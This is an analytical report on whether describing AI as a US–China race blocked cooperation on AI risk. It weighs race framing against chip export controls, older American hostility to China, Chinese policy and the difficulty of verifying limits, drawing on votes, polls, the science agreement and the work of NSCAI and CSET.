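# Whether US–China race framing prevented cooperation on AI risk

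## The question and how it can be tested

The United States and China together account for most of the world's progress in artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). A rule on dangerous AI systems that leaves out either country will therefore miss much of what it is meant to cover. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, but they had not agreed to any limit that either could verify the other was keeping.

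Over roughly the past decade, American companies, officials and researchers came to describe AI as a race against China. Critics say this framing made agreement on AI risk politically impossible. Others answer that agreement would have failed anyway because of China's own conduct, hostility in Washington that predates the AI debate, American restrictions on chip sales, or the difficulty of checking what a rival does with its computers. The answer affects what to do next, because changing the language would be an easy remedy if the framing prevented agreement, but would help little if chip restrictions or the difficulty of checking did.

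Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them must win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a clear example from President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A threat narrative presents Chinese AI as a danger to American security in order to justify a policy, but it need not describe a contest that someone must win. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Taken alone, that sentence is a threat narrative but not race framing. Securitization, a term from international relations, means presenting an issue as a threat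 to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that securitization largely drives talk of an AI cold war.

The US goal in this race has changed. Under President Joe Biden it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. According to Transformer, influential people in Washington believed that whoever built AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. For David Sacks, who served as his AI czar, winning means having the world run on American technology. Sacks's goal probably leaves more room for diplomacy, because a government that expects a decisive advantage will see any slowdown as surrender, while one that wants market share can sign an incident agreement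 and keep selling its technology.

Superintelligence (SI) ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability, but since September 2026 it has also been the US government's word for AI in its talks with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders agreed on the term, but the Chinese text of the same agreement uses "AI".

### The claim as a chain of causes

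The critics claim that policymakers adopt researchers' description of Chinese AI as a threat, which makes compromise with China politically damaging in Washington. In their account, the Chinese government then sees the American posture as hostile, and the two countries reach no agreement.

Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, makes a strong version of this argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He starts with compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI development by restricting the hardware it runs on. He says its proponents first worried about misuse of AI in general, then narrowed their focus to China in 2021 and 2022. In his account, former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, then drove the policy from inside the White House and the Commerce Department. This led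 to the export controls of October 2022, which required a licence to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from the US to China. Triolo concludes that American policy "has blocked—and will continue to preclude" progress towards an international safety regime. The second half of that claim is a forecast made in 2025, which we can check against the events of 2026.

There is less evidence for the middle of the chain. Transformer gives a small example from 2026 of the political damage that compromise can bring. Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The harm was real but light, and Sanders was not negotiating anything. The same article also offers some evidence of how Beijing interprets American hostility. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer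 of 2025, a Chinese participant said that Trump's new AI Action Plan, whose first line declares a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. A remark by one unnamed participant does not show how China's leaders read the Plan, but it suggests a specific mechanism, in which race framing weakens the people inside China who would have argued for a deal.

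Critics of the race framing disagree about who started it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* attributes arms-race talk since the mid-2010s mainly to industry, which used it to resist regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. That same year, the researchers Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. The origin of the framing matters for the first link because, if companies would have used it anyway, more careful researchers would have changed little, even if the framing did all the harm that critics allege.

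Some versions of the claim are milder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race narrative reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". This is a complaint about how much governments agree to, so it could be true even if they reach many agreements. Rendall and colleagues worry mostly about the future. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the American race narrative takes hold.

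### Four rival explanations

Beijing may not have wanted the agreements on offer. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from a 2023 summit in Britain, but did not join the intergovernmental statement at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Chinese policy and conduct could explain the lack of cooperation even if China was not racing. A government can decline talks because it distrusts their purpose or wants to punish the other side over something unrelated to AI.

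Older American hostility toward China could instead explain the lack of cooperation. By the time AI risk reached policy, US policymakers may have distrusted China so much that they ruled out cooperation on AI as they did in other fields. Siddiqui and colleagues date semiconductor export controls to 2020, under the first Trump administration, and find a good deal of continuity from Trump to Biden and back to Trump. On this view, race framing is a symptom of existing distrust, which shaped how people talked about AI as it did other issues involving China.

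The chip export controls might also explain the failure to cooperate, regardless of the rhetoric that accompanied them. Beijing could reasonably treat a licensing rule as a better guide to American intentions than a speech, because the rule costs American chipmakers sales. Such a rule is a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a party without that intent would not accept the loss. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls and Chinese retaliation each prompt more of the other.

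The question is easier to test because words and actions have sometimes differed. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by conditionally allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The opposite combination occurred in November 2026. On the 16th, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Three days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen and held hands, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

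The remaining explanation is the difficulty of verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is hard to count, and estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. They add that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would undermine any limit that relies on controlling chips. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. If this is right, even two governments on excellent terms might fail to cooperate on AI risk.

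These explanations overlap. If race framing produced the chip controls, as Triolo thinks, then the framing may have prevented cooperation through them, and the controls are a rival explanation only to the extent that Washington would have imposed them anyway. Real competition could also have caused both the framing and the failure to agree, without the framing causing the failure. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

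### What "prevented" means

Some agreements on AI are much harder to reach than others, so race framing could have prevented some kinds of cooperation but not others. This report therefore separates four levels of cooperation.

Regular talks are the easiest form of cooperation. An example is the dialogue that both governments announced in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts. Saying that something prevented cooperation at this level means that officials never met or met only once. Only official talks between government representatives, which diplomats also call Track I, count. Track II dialogues are meetings between experts who do not speak for their governments. In one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists from both countries endorsed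 "red lines" for AI systems, but their signatures bound neither government.

A joint statement is harder because both sides have to accept the same words. An example is the agreement between Biden and Xi on keeping AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. A hostile climate might partially prevent this kind of cooperation, with the two sides still issuing a statement but leaving out most of its content.

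A working incident channel needs staff and procedures as well as an agreement. The September 2026 agreement promised a channel, but on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are bad enough to pass on. A channel could fail at that stage because of administrative neglect rather than hostility.

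The hardest level of cooperation to reach is a verified limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train any one system, with inspectors in the data centres. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of any AI arms control agreement. The verification explanation is strongest at this level and has almost no force for talks, which don't require inspectors.

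Delay complicates the question. If regular talks could have begun in 2023 but did not begin until 2026, then something prevented them for three years, though not permanently.

### Ten dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | China's State Council publishes a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 | Transformer |
| 2020 | The first Trump administration begins semiconductor export controls | Siddiqui and colleagues |
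| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI warns that America is not sufficiently prepared | Transformer |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration imposes broad chip export controls | Transformer |
| 2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| November 2024 | A US congressional commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI | Rendall and colleagues |
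| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Transformer |
| September 2026 | The two governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | ChinaTechNews.com |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year | The Straits Times |

### Four tests

The simplest test is whether race framing came before a refusal to cooperate. If the refusal came first, it must have had another cause. The test can't show that the framing caused a later refusal. It is useful mainly for early episodes, because Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, and nearly every refusal after that year passes.

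A more demanding test is whether cooperation falls when race framing grows stronger and recovers when it weakens, as it should if the framing reduces cooperation. Official documents and speeches are a better measure of the framing than researchers' essays, because Beijing has more reason to respond to official statements. With any measure, the effect of the framing is hard to isolate, because American race language tends to change when the president changes, and much else changes at the same time.

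Negotiators' stated reasons can be found in what they objected to. The Chinese participant in Shanghai objected to a sentence in a plan. China's foreign and commerce ministries, responding to the rule of 16 November 2026, objected to a restriction on chips. Objections of the first kind support the race-framing explanation, and those of the second kind support the chip-controls explanation. Neither kind can be taken entirely at face value, because governments raise the complaints they hope will win concessions, and Beijing can hope for looser chip rules more easily than for milder rhetoric.

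The test of sufficiency is whether another cause alone would have been enough to prevent cooperation. It requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one condition had been different, so it depends on judgement more than the other tests do. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Timing | Variation | Stated reasons | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
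| Race framing | Race language precedes the failure | Cooperation falls as race language hardens | Objections to American rhetoric and aims | Without the framing, agreement was within reach |
| Chinese policy and conduct | Chinese reluctance predates the framing or follows unrelated disputes | Cooperation follows Beijing's priorities | Taiwan, sovereignty or other Chinese grievances | Beijing would have refused a friendly offer |
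| Older American hostility | Barriers predate concern about AI risk | AI cooperation moves with cooperation in other fields | Spying, trade or human rights | Washington would have refused without any AI race |
| Chip export controls | Cooperation fails after new controls | Cooperation moves with each tightening or loosening | Objections to the controls by name | Controls under neutral language would have done the same |
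| Verification | Verified limits are absent before and after the framing | Talks come and go; verified limits never appear | Doubts about cheating and intrusive inspection | Friendly governments would also have failed at the hardest level |

A case can satisfy more than one row. Suppose that in some year the chip controls and the race framing were each enough to stop an agreement. Removing only one would not have produced an agreement, so someone applying the sufficiency test carelessly could conclude that neither prevented it. The useful questions are what would have happened if both were absent, and whether one would have existed without the other.

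## Washington's turn against China before AI risk reached policy

If older American hostility explains the lack of cooperation on AI, Washington should have refused to work with China before fears of losing an AI race emerged in 2017, and for reasons that had little to do with AI. One major refusal clearly predates those fears. Several others came between 2017 and 2019, so their stated reasons are better evidence than their dates.

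### Restrictions from 2011 to 2019

The Wolf Amendment became law in April 2011 as a clause in a spending bill. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using federal money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, wrote it. In a statement carried in SpaceRef's *Wolf*, he objected to the role of China's military, the People's Liberation Army, in the country's space programme. He also complained that John Holdren, the head of the White House science office, had spent 21 days in China in one year while Congress learned very little about the resulting agreements.

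Wolf called the clause noncontroversial because negotiators from both parties had accepted it and President Barack Obama had signed it. China-US Focus's *US-China Space Cooperation* (2011) argues instead that the clause contradicted Obama's policy of expanding space cooperation and passed because the government urgently needed a budget. If so, we can't infer from the votes for the bill how many members wanted the ban.

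Some official work with China also continued despite the ban. Holdren spoke about climate science and other topics at a formal US–China dialogue that year, according to the legal opinion in SpaceRef's *Office of Science and Technology Policy–Bilateral Activities with China*. In 2013 NASA resumed work with China on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape and gravity, as Kulacki (2013) reported in *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation*. A later version of the ban lets agencies work with China if they consult the FBI and certify that the work poses no risk of transferring technology, according to Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*.

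The next major statement of hostility was the Trump administration's *National Security Strategy* (2017), in which the White House accused China and Russia of trying to erode American security and prosperity by making economies less fair and building up their militaries. It mentions AI only briefly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Giving the New National Security Strategy the Attention It Deserves* that the strategy's judgements closely followed those of the Bush and Obama administrations. If so, the strategy was a blunter version of an existing view, and the turn began well before anyone in government talked about winning at AI.

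Washington's main grievance against China in 2018 was technology transfer. That March the United States challenged China's rules on imported technology at the World Trade Organization, saying they discriminated against foreigners. China revised the rules a year later, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025). The tariffs that began in the summer of 2018 rested on similar complaints about forced technology transfer and stolen intellectual property.

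That August, Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence bill. One section required the government to identify "emerging" technologies that needed export controls. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* traces the section to a concern in Congress that American companies investing abroad could hand over critical technology that no export rule covered. In November the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI (Jones Day, *The Emerging List of "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"*, 2018).

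In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the list of foreign firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. The department cited alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. American officials had also worried for years that China could spy through Huawei's network equipment.

The stated reasons for these acts were military power, trade, stolen technology and sanctions. AI was at most one item among many. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) thought that great-power competition had returned to Washington and that AI had then "gotten caught up" in it. Even as critics of the arms-race framing, they described it as a product of the rivalry. But AI and the rivalry were already linked by 2018, since the defence bill that contained the export law also created the National Security Commission on AI. The timing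 test therefore gives a clear result only for the Wolf Amendment.

### Votes and opinion polls

Congress passed the Wolf Amendment and the export law inside much larger bills, so the vote counts are weak evidence of attitudes to China. Two votes on 10 January 2023 are more useful, because they show that a bitterly divided House of Representatives could still mostly agree on China. The House voted 365–65 to create a select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Republicans voted 219–0 in favour and Democrats 146–65, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, January 10th, 2023* (2023). On the same day, the House split exactly along party lines, 221–211, over a committee to investigate the "weaponization" of the federal government.

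The vote came three months after the October 2022 chip rules, so its date can't show that hostility came first. The debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States* (2023), is better evidence. Tom Cole, who opened for the Republicans, brought up COVID-19, supply chains, intellectual property theft, spying, TikTok, the South China Sea and Taiwan. He mentioned semiconductors as a product that Americans were short of, but he never mentioned AI.

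Speaker Kevin McCarthy claimed a "bipartisan consensus that the era of trusting Communist China is over". This somewhat overstated the agreement, as about three in ten of the Democrats who voted were opposed. Jim McGovern, who led for the Democrats, voted yes but worried that the committee would spread conspiracy theories and feed anti-Asian hate. He also took credit for laws on forced labour in Xinjiang and on repression in Tibet and Hong Kong, which suggests that many Democrats supported a hard line on China for their own reasons, mostly human rights.

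The committee could investigate and recommend but not legislate, so a yes vote committed members to very little. The vote shows that being tough on China was popular in both parties, but it is weaker evidence that the same members would have blocked an agreement on AI accidents.

American public opinion of China also worsened, though later than Washington's. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) gives the Pew Research Center's full series since 2005.

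| Year | Unfavourable view of China (spring) | Event that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 36% (phone) | Wolf Amendment |
| 2017 | 47% (phone) | National Security Strategy |
| 2018 | 48% (phone) | Tariffs; Export Control Reform Act |
| 2019 | 60% (phone) | Huawei listing |
| 2020 | 66% (phone), 79% (online) | Pew moves from phone to online surveys |
| 2023 | 83% (online) | House select committee |
| 2024 | 81% (online) | Renewal of the science agreement |
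| 2026 | 71% (online) | Announcement of the AI dialogue |

The phone and online surveys from early 2020 differ by 13 points, so much of the apparent rise from 60% in 2019 to 83% in 2023 probably comes from the switch from phone to online polling. In the phone surveys, the unfavourable share jumped by 12 points between 2018 and 2019 and reached 73% by the summer of 2020. In the online surveys, it rose by only four points between 2020 and the peak in 2023. Most of the souring had therefore happened by the end of 2020, well before AGI became a common topic in Washington.

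Voters don't seem to have pushed Congress into the early restrictions. In 2011, 52% of Americans had a favourable view of China, and the share with an unfavourable view fell eight points in the year to spring 2017.

Since 2023, Americans have become less hostile to China even as officials have talked of an AI race. The share with an unfavourable view of China had fallen to 71% by March 2026, the latest reading, although the White House had declared a race for global dominance in AI in July 2025. The share who call China an enemy fell from 42% in spring 2024 to 28% in January 2026. These figures count against the idea that talk of an AI race drives public hostility. They are weaker evidence against the critics' main claim, which is about the political risk of compromise in Washington. Among Republicans, 44% still call China an enemy, against 14% of Democrats, and Republican politicians have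 to care more about opinion in their own party.

### The Science and Technology Agreement

The best record of how this hostility affected cooperation is the US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), it was the countries' first major agreement and grew to include about 70 narrower agreements and protocols, on subjects from influenza to nuclear safety.

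The US–China science agreement survived the first years of Washington's turn against China. Trump's first administration renewed it in 2018, the same year it imposed the tariffs, after adding terms on intellectual property. Renewal was harder when the agreement was next due to expire, in August 2023. The Biden administration agreed to a six-month extension and then to another in February 2024, as Han and Razdan report in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years with 'guardrails'*. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024 while negotiations continued. On 13 December the two governments signed a protocol renewing it for five years from the day it lapsed.

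By then, American critics had specific complaints. US patent officials had identified over 400 Chinese patents from joint projects that China commercialised with no commercial benefit to the United States, and China had reportedly withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for vaccines. A less suspicious government might have made the same complaints, so they partly support the explanation based on China's own conduct.

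The new agreement is much narrower. Seligsohn and Kennedy write in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* that the old agreement also applied to universities and was generally read as covering the social sciences. The new one covers only work between the two governments in the hard sciences. Washington also obtained an annex on sharing data and provisions against the arbitrary detention of visiting scientists. According to China IPR, joint work on technology now needs advance clearance within the US government.

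Whether the new text excludes AI is slightly less clear than most reports suggest. The State Department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* lists AI and quantum computing among those technologies. Lan (2024), in the Chinese state magazine article *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, also says the agreement excludes AI. But CSIS and China IPR both discuss the published wording, and neither mentions a clause that names AI. In practice, the general limits on scope and the American clearance process probably exclude it.

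The State Department's phrase also concerns the *development* of technology. Warning another government about an AI accident is not joint development, so the exclusion is weak evidence of whether Washington would have accepted a channel for such warnings.

Washington objected to sharing such technologies with China, not to sharing them in general. It extended its science agreement with Japan indefinitely, with a focus on critical and emerging technologies, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States and Japan Extend Science and Technology Agreement Indefinitely*. By December 2024, though, ordinary distrust of China and fear of losing an AI race both gave Washington reason to exclude China, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

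John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House select committee, condemned even the narrow renewal as an attempt to tie the incoming Trump administration's hands, as McKenzie (2024) reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. The House had also passed a bill, the *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024*, to make the administration notify Congress before any renewal. The State Department had already excluded AI from the agreement, and the remaining subjects included earthquake data, so fear of Chinese AI can't explain much of the Republican hostility to the renewal.

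### Whether hostility was enough

The United States and China kept reaching agreements in 2026, even though roughly seven in ten Americans disliked China. In May, Trump and Xi set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, as Tekin (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi reached trade, security agreements during their summit in China*. Xinhua's list from Xi's visit that September, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts and cooperation against narcotics, alongside the AI dialogue and incident channel. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

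This reply is strong against the claim that hostility ruled out all cooperation, but weaker against the narrower claim that it ruled out cooperation on anything strategic. The Board of Trade handles non-sensitive goods, and the science agreement covers basic research. ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from a Chinese state outlet, likewise describes the surviving scientific exchanges as focused on non-sensitive fields. AI is among the most sensitive technologies, so agreements on beef and Boeing aircraft are little evidence that the two countries could have cooperated on it.

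The careful version still has to explain why Washington would refuse even to talk about a sensitive technology. Classing AI as sensitive is a good reason not to share it, but a weak reason to avoid discussing accidents, and may be a reason to discuss them. In September 2026 the US government agreed to a dialogue on AI risks while still restricting Chinese access to AI chips. Hostility was therefore not enough to prevent regular talks or an agreement to build an incident channel.

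A verified limit is different, because Congress would probably have to approve it. The science agreement is not a treaty that needs Senate ratification, so Biden could renew it over Republican protests. A president can also hold talks or issue a joint statement without a vote. But a binding treaty to cap AI training would need two-thirds of the Senate, and letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would probably require new laws. It is hard to imagine the Congress of 2023 agreeing to either, even if nobody had called AI a race. Congress could try to block lesser forms of cooperation by cutting off funding, as Wolf did, but the history of his amendment suggests that a determined administration can find ways around such a ban.

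Hostility also doesn't explain the timing of AI talks well. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024, when 81% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, close to the peak. Constant distrust can't be the whole reason they did not keep meeting, since it did not prevent that meeting.

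## What security-minded AI researchers said about China, 2018–2023

The critics say researchers first gave Washington its picture of Chinese AI as a threat. Most of these researchers published their views, so we can check how strongly they spoke and whether they did so before officials did.

### Early warnings about race rhetoric

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, were among the first to write about an AI race with China. They finished their warning about race rhetoric in November 2017, a few months after China's State Council published its AI plan. They treated the rhetoric and an actual race as separate dangers. They wanted people to stop calling the rush to build powerful AI a race, and looked for other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. But they also thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announced ambition to lead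 the world in AI and companies' competition for scarce talent.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning was well received, at least among academics. They shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a later collection of Cambridge essays whose contributors warn that the race framing can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

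Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, also doubted the US–China race framing. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races between many countries, and called a face-off between the United States and China unlikely because AI is general-purpose software. *Killer Apps* (2019) called the arms-race narrative "a mistaken view of the risks from AI" and argued that belief in a race could push countries into deploying unsafe systems.

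A 2018 commentary in Defense One rejected the phrase "arms race" but still described a contest, and a broader one. It argued that AI would affect national competitiveness well beyond the military, and pointed out that China had plans to lead while the United States had no strategy of its own.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The strongest race language of the period came from an official body, the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), in its final report of March 2021. In the report's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". That sentence is plainly race framing, and it comes before the line about China's plans quoted earlier as an example of a threat narrative. Schmidt and Work considered China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications.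 They also described a competition of values, and called China's use of AI at home a "chilling precedent" for anyone who cared about individual liberty.

The chapters are more measured than the letter. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners accepted that most indexes put the United States ahead, and gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it within ten years. They wrote that China's AI research and companies would not worry them on security grounds if the country did not have an authoritarian single-party regime. They opposed cutting all ties and proposed "targeted disentanglement" in a few key sectors.

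Chips were one of those sectors. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the commission wanted to make it official policy to keep China's chip industry two generations behind America's, as regulators had long done in practice. The commissioners also wanted funding, including $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for American chip manufacturing. An alarming account of China helped to justify those requests, which is a reason to read it with some caution, though it may still be accurate.

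The same report also recommended that the government open new talks with China. The table compares the report's main proposals for cooperation, from the strategy chapter and NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, with the levels of cooperation used here.

| Proposal | Level of cooperation | Difficulty or condition the commission noted |
|---|---|---|
| A regular high-level dialogue with China on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies | Regular talks | The dialogue should also press China to follow international norms |
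| A strategic security dialogue with China that covers military AI | Regular talks | China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade |
| A public pledge that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, with similar pledges from China and Russia | Joint statement | Nobody could verify the pledges |
| Research on how to verify limits on AI-enabled weapons | Groundwork for a verified limit | No technical means of verification existed |

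The commission argued for the nuclear pledge on the grounds that each country has less reason to build a risky automated launch system if it trusts that its rivals are not building one. The commissioners also thought China might want official talks, because Chinese experts had taken an active part in several Track II dialogues on military AI over the previous year.

The commissioners were much less hopeful about a ban on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes their view that Chinese and Russian commitments to one "likely would be empty ones". That view is hard to reconcile with asking the same two governments for a nuclear pledge that nobody could check. The most likely explanation is that human control over nuclear launches was already American policy, so the pledge would take nothing away from the United States, whereas a ban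 would take away weapons it wanted. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the commissioners had used distrust of China and Russia as a reason to race ahead.

Both the critics and their opponents can therefore quote the report in support of their views. I think the critics have the stronger case on emphasis, because the letter from Schmidt and Work, the part a busy official was most likely to read, includes the words "must win" but nothing about talking to China. Even so, the commission considered winning and talking compatible, and it listed principles for continued cooperation with competitors as one of two prerequisites for winning.

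It is also doubtful that the commission spoke for researchers worried about AI risk. According to NSCAI's list of members, leaders of congressional committees nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three. The members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle. The commissioner with the clearest ties to AI-risk research was Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Richard Burr, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, nominated him.

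### CSET on controls and on Chinese weakness

Matheny was also the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University opened in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

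CSET researchers argued early for restricting China's access to chipmaking technology. Carrick Flynn published a brief on export controls for AI in February 2020. That September, Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Saif Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that the United States needed controls "to ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips". In the same testimony, he recommended looking for ways to collaborate with China in order to build confidence and "avoid races to the bottom". Khan joined the National Security Council staff a month later and was one of several CSET alumni who worked on the October 2022 chip rules.

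Khan's testimony is milder than the commission's letter. He wanted democracies to keep a lead and explained why China should not have it, so his argument is mainly a threat narrative.

Other CSET work made China look less formidable. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold examined Chinese government budgets and estimated that Beijing spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. American commentators at the time often claimed that it was spending tens of billions a year.

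In June 2023, Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published the best-known correction, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that Chinese language models were two or three years behind American ones and relied heavily on research published abroad. American companies were warning Congress at the time that regulation would let China win, much as Zuckerberg had in 2018. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead.

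The argument that regulation is safe because China is far behind is a good answer to the companies, but it still assumes a contest. By that reasoning, regulation becomes less safe as China catches up. By 2026 McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

The two kinds of CSET research are also more compatible than they first appear. Chip controls work only if China can't easily make its own chips, so evidence of Chinese weakness can both calm fears of losing a race and show where pressure would hurt China most. A reader who already wanted to hold China back could find support in both kinds of research.

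### Jacobin's accusation

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), by Jacob Davis in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, accused longtermists of "quietly pressing the White House" for years to adopt a more aggressive policy toward China. Longtermism, which many effective altruists hold, is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Davis called longtermists "key players" in the October 2022 export controls.

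Davis bases his case on public documents, citing the testimony of Matheny and Khan, their later jobs in the White House, and a statement in one of the rules that China uses supercomputers to design weapons, analyse battlefields and monitor its citizens. The testimony and the jobs show that people who had publicly recommended chip controls were in a position to bring them about.

The wording of the rule is much weaker evidence. Davis thought it could have come from a CSET paper, but any conventional China hawk would have listed nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance, and none of these is a distinctively longtermist worry. His inclusion of Eric Schmidt is also a stretch. Schmidt has said that doomsday scenarios deserve thought, but he ran Google for a decade and has mostly argued for building AI faster. Davis allowed that the controls might not be the direct work of longtermists, but thought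 that even then longtermists had given them their "enthusiastic approval". That is easy to accept, at least for the people he names from CSET, but it doesn't show that they caused the policy.

The magazine's next article on the subject, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), was bolder, saying that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. By August 2026, Jacobin had turned its attention to Silicon Valley. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) blames the industry for promoting the idea of an existential struggle with China and argues that it uses this idea to escape regulation. Both accusations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Researchers who feared the technology might have changed their language if someone had shown them that it was doing harm, but companies that profit from the framing have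 an incentive to keep it.

### The Effective Altruism Forum exchange

The closest thing to testimony from inside the movement is a November 2024 argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread that Ben West started. A congressional commission had just recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and several commenters feared that effective altruists had helped bring about the recommendation, especially through *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had once worked for an effective altruist fund.

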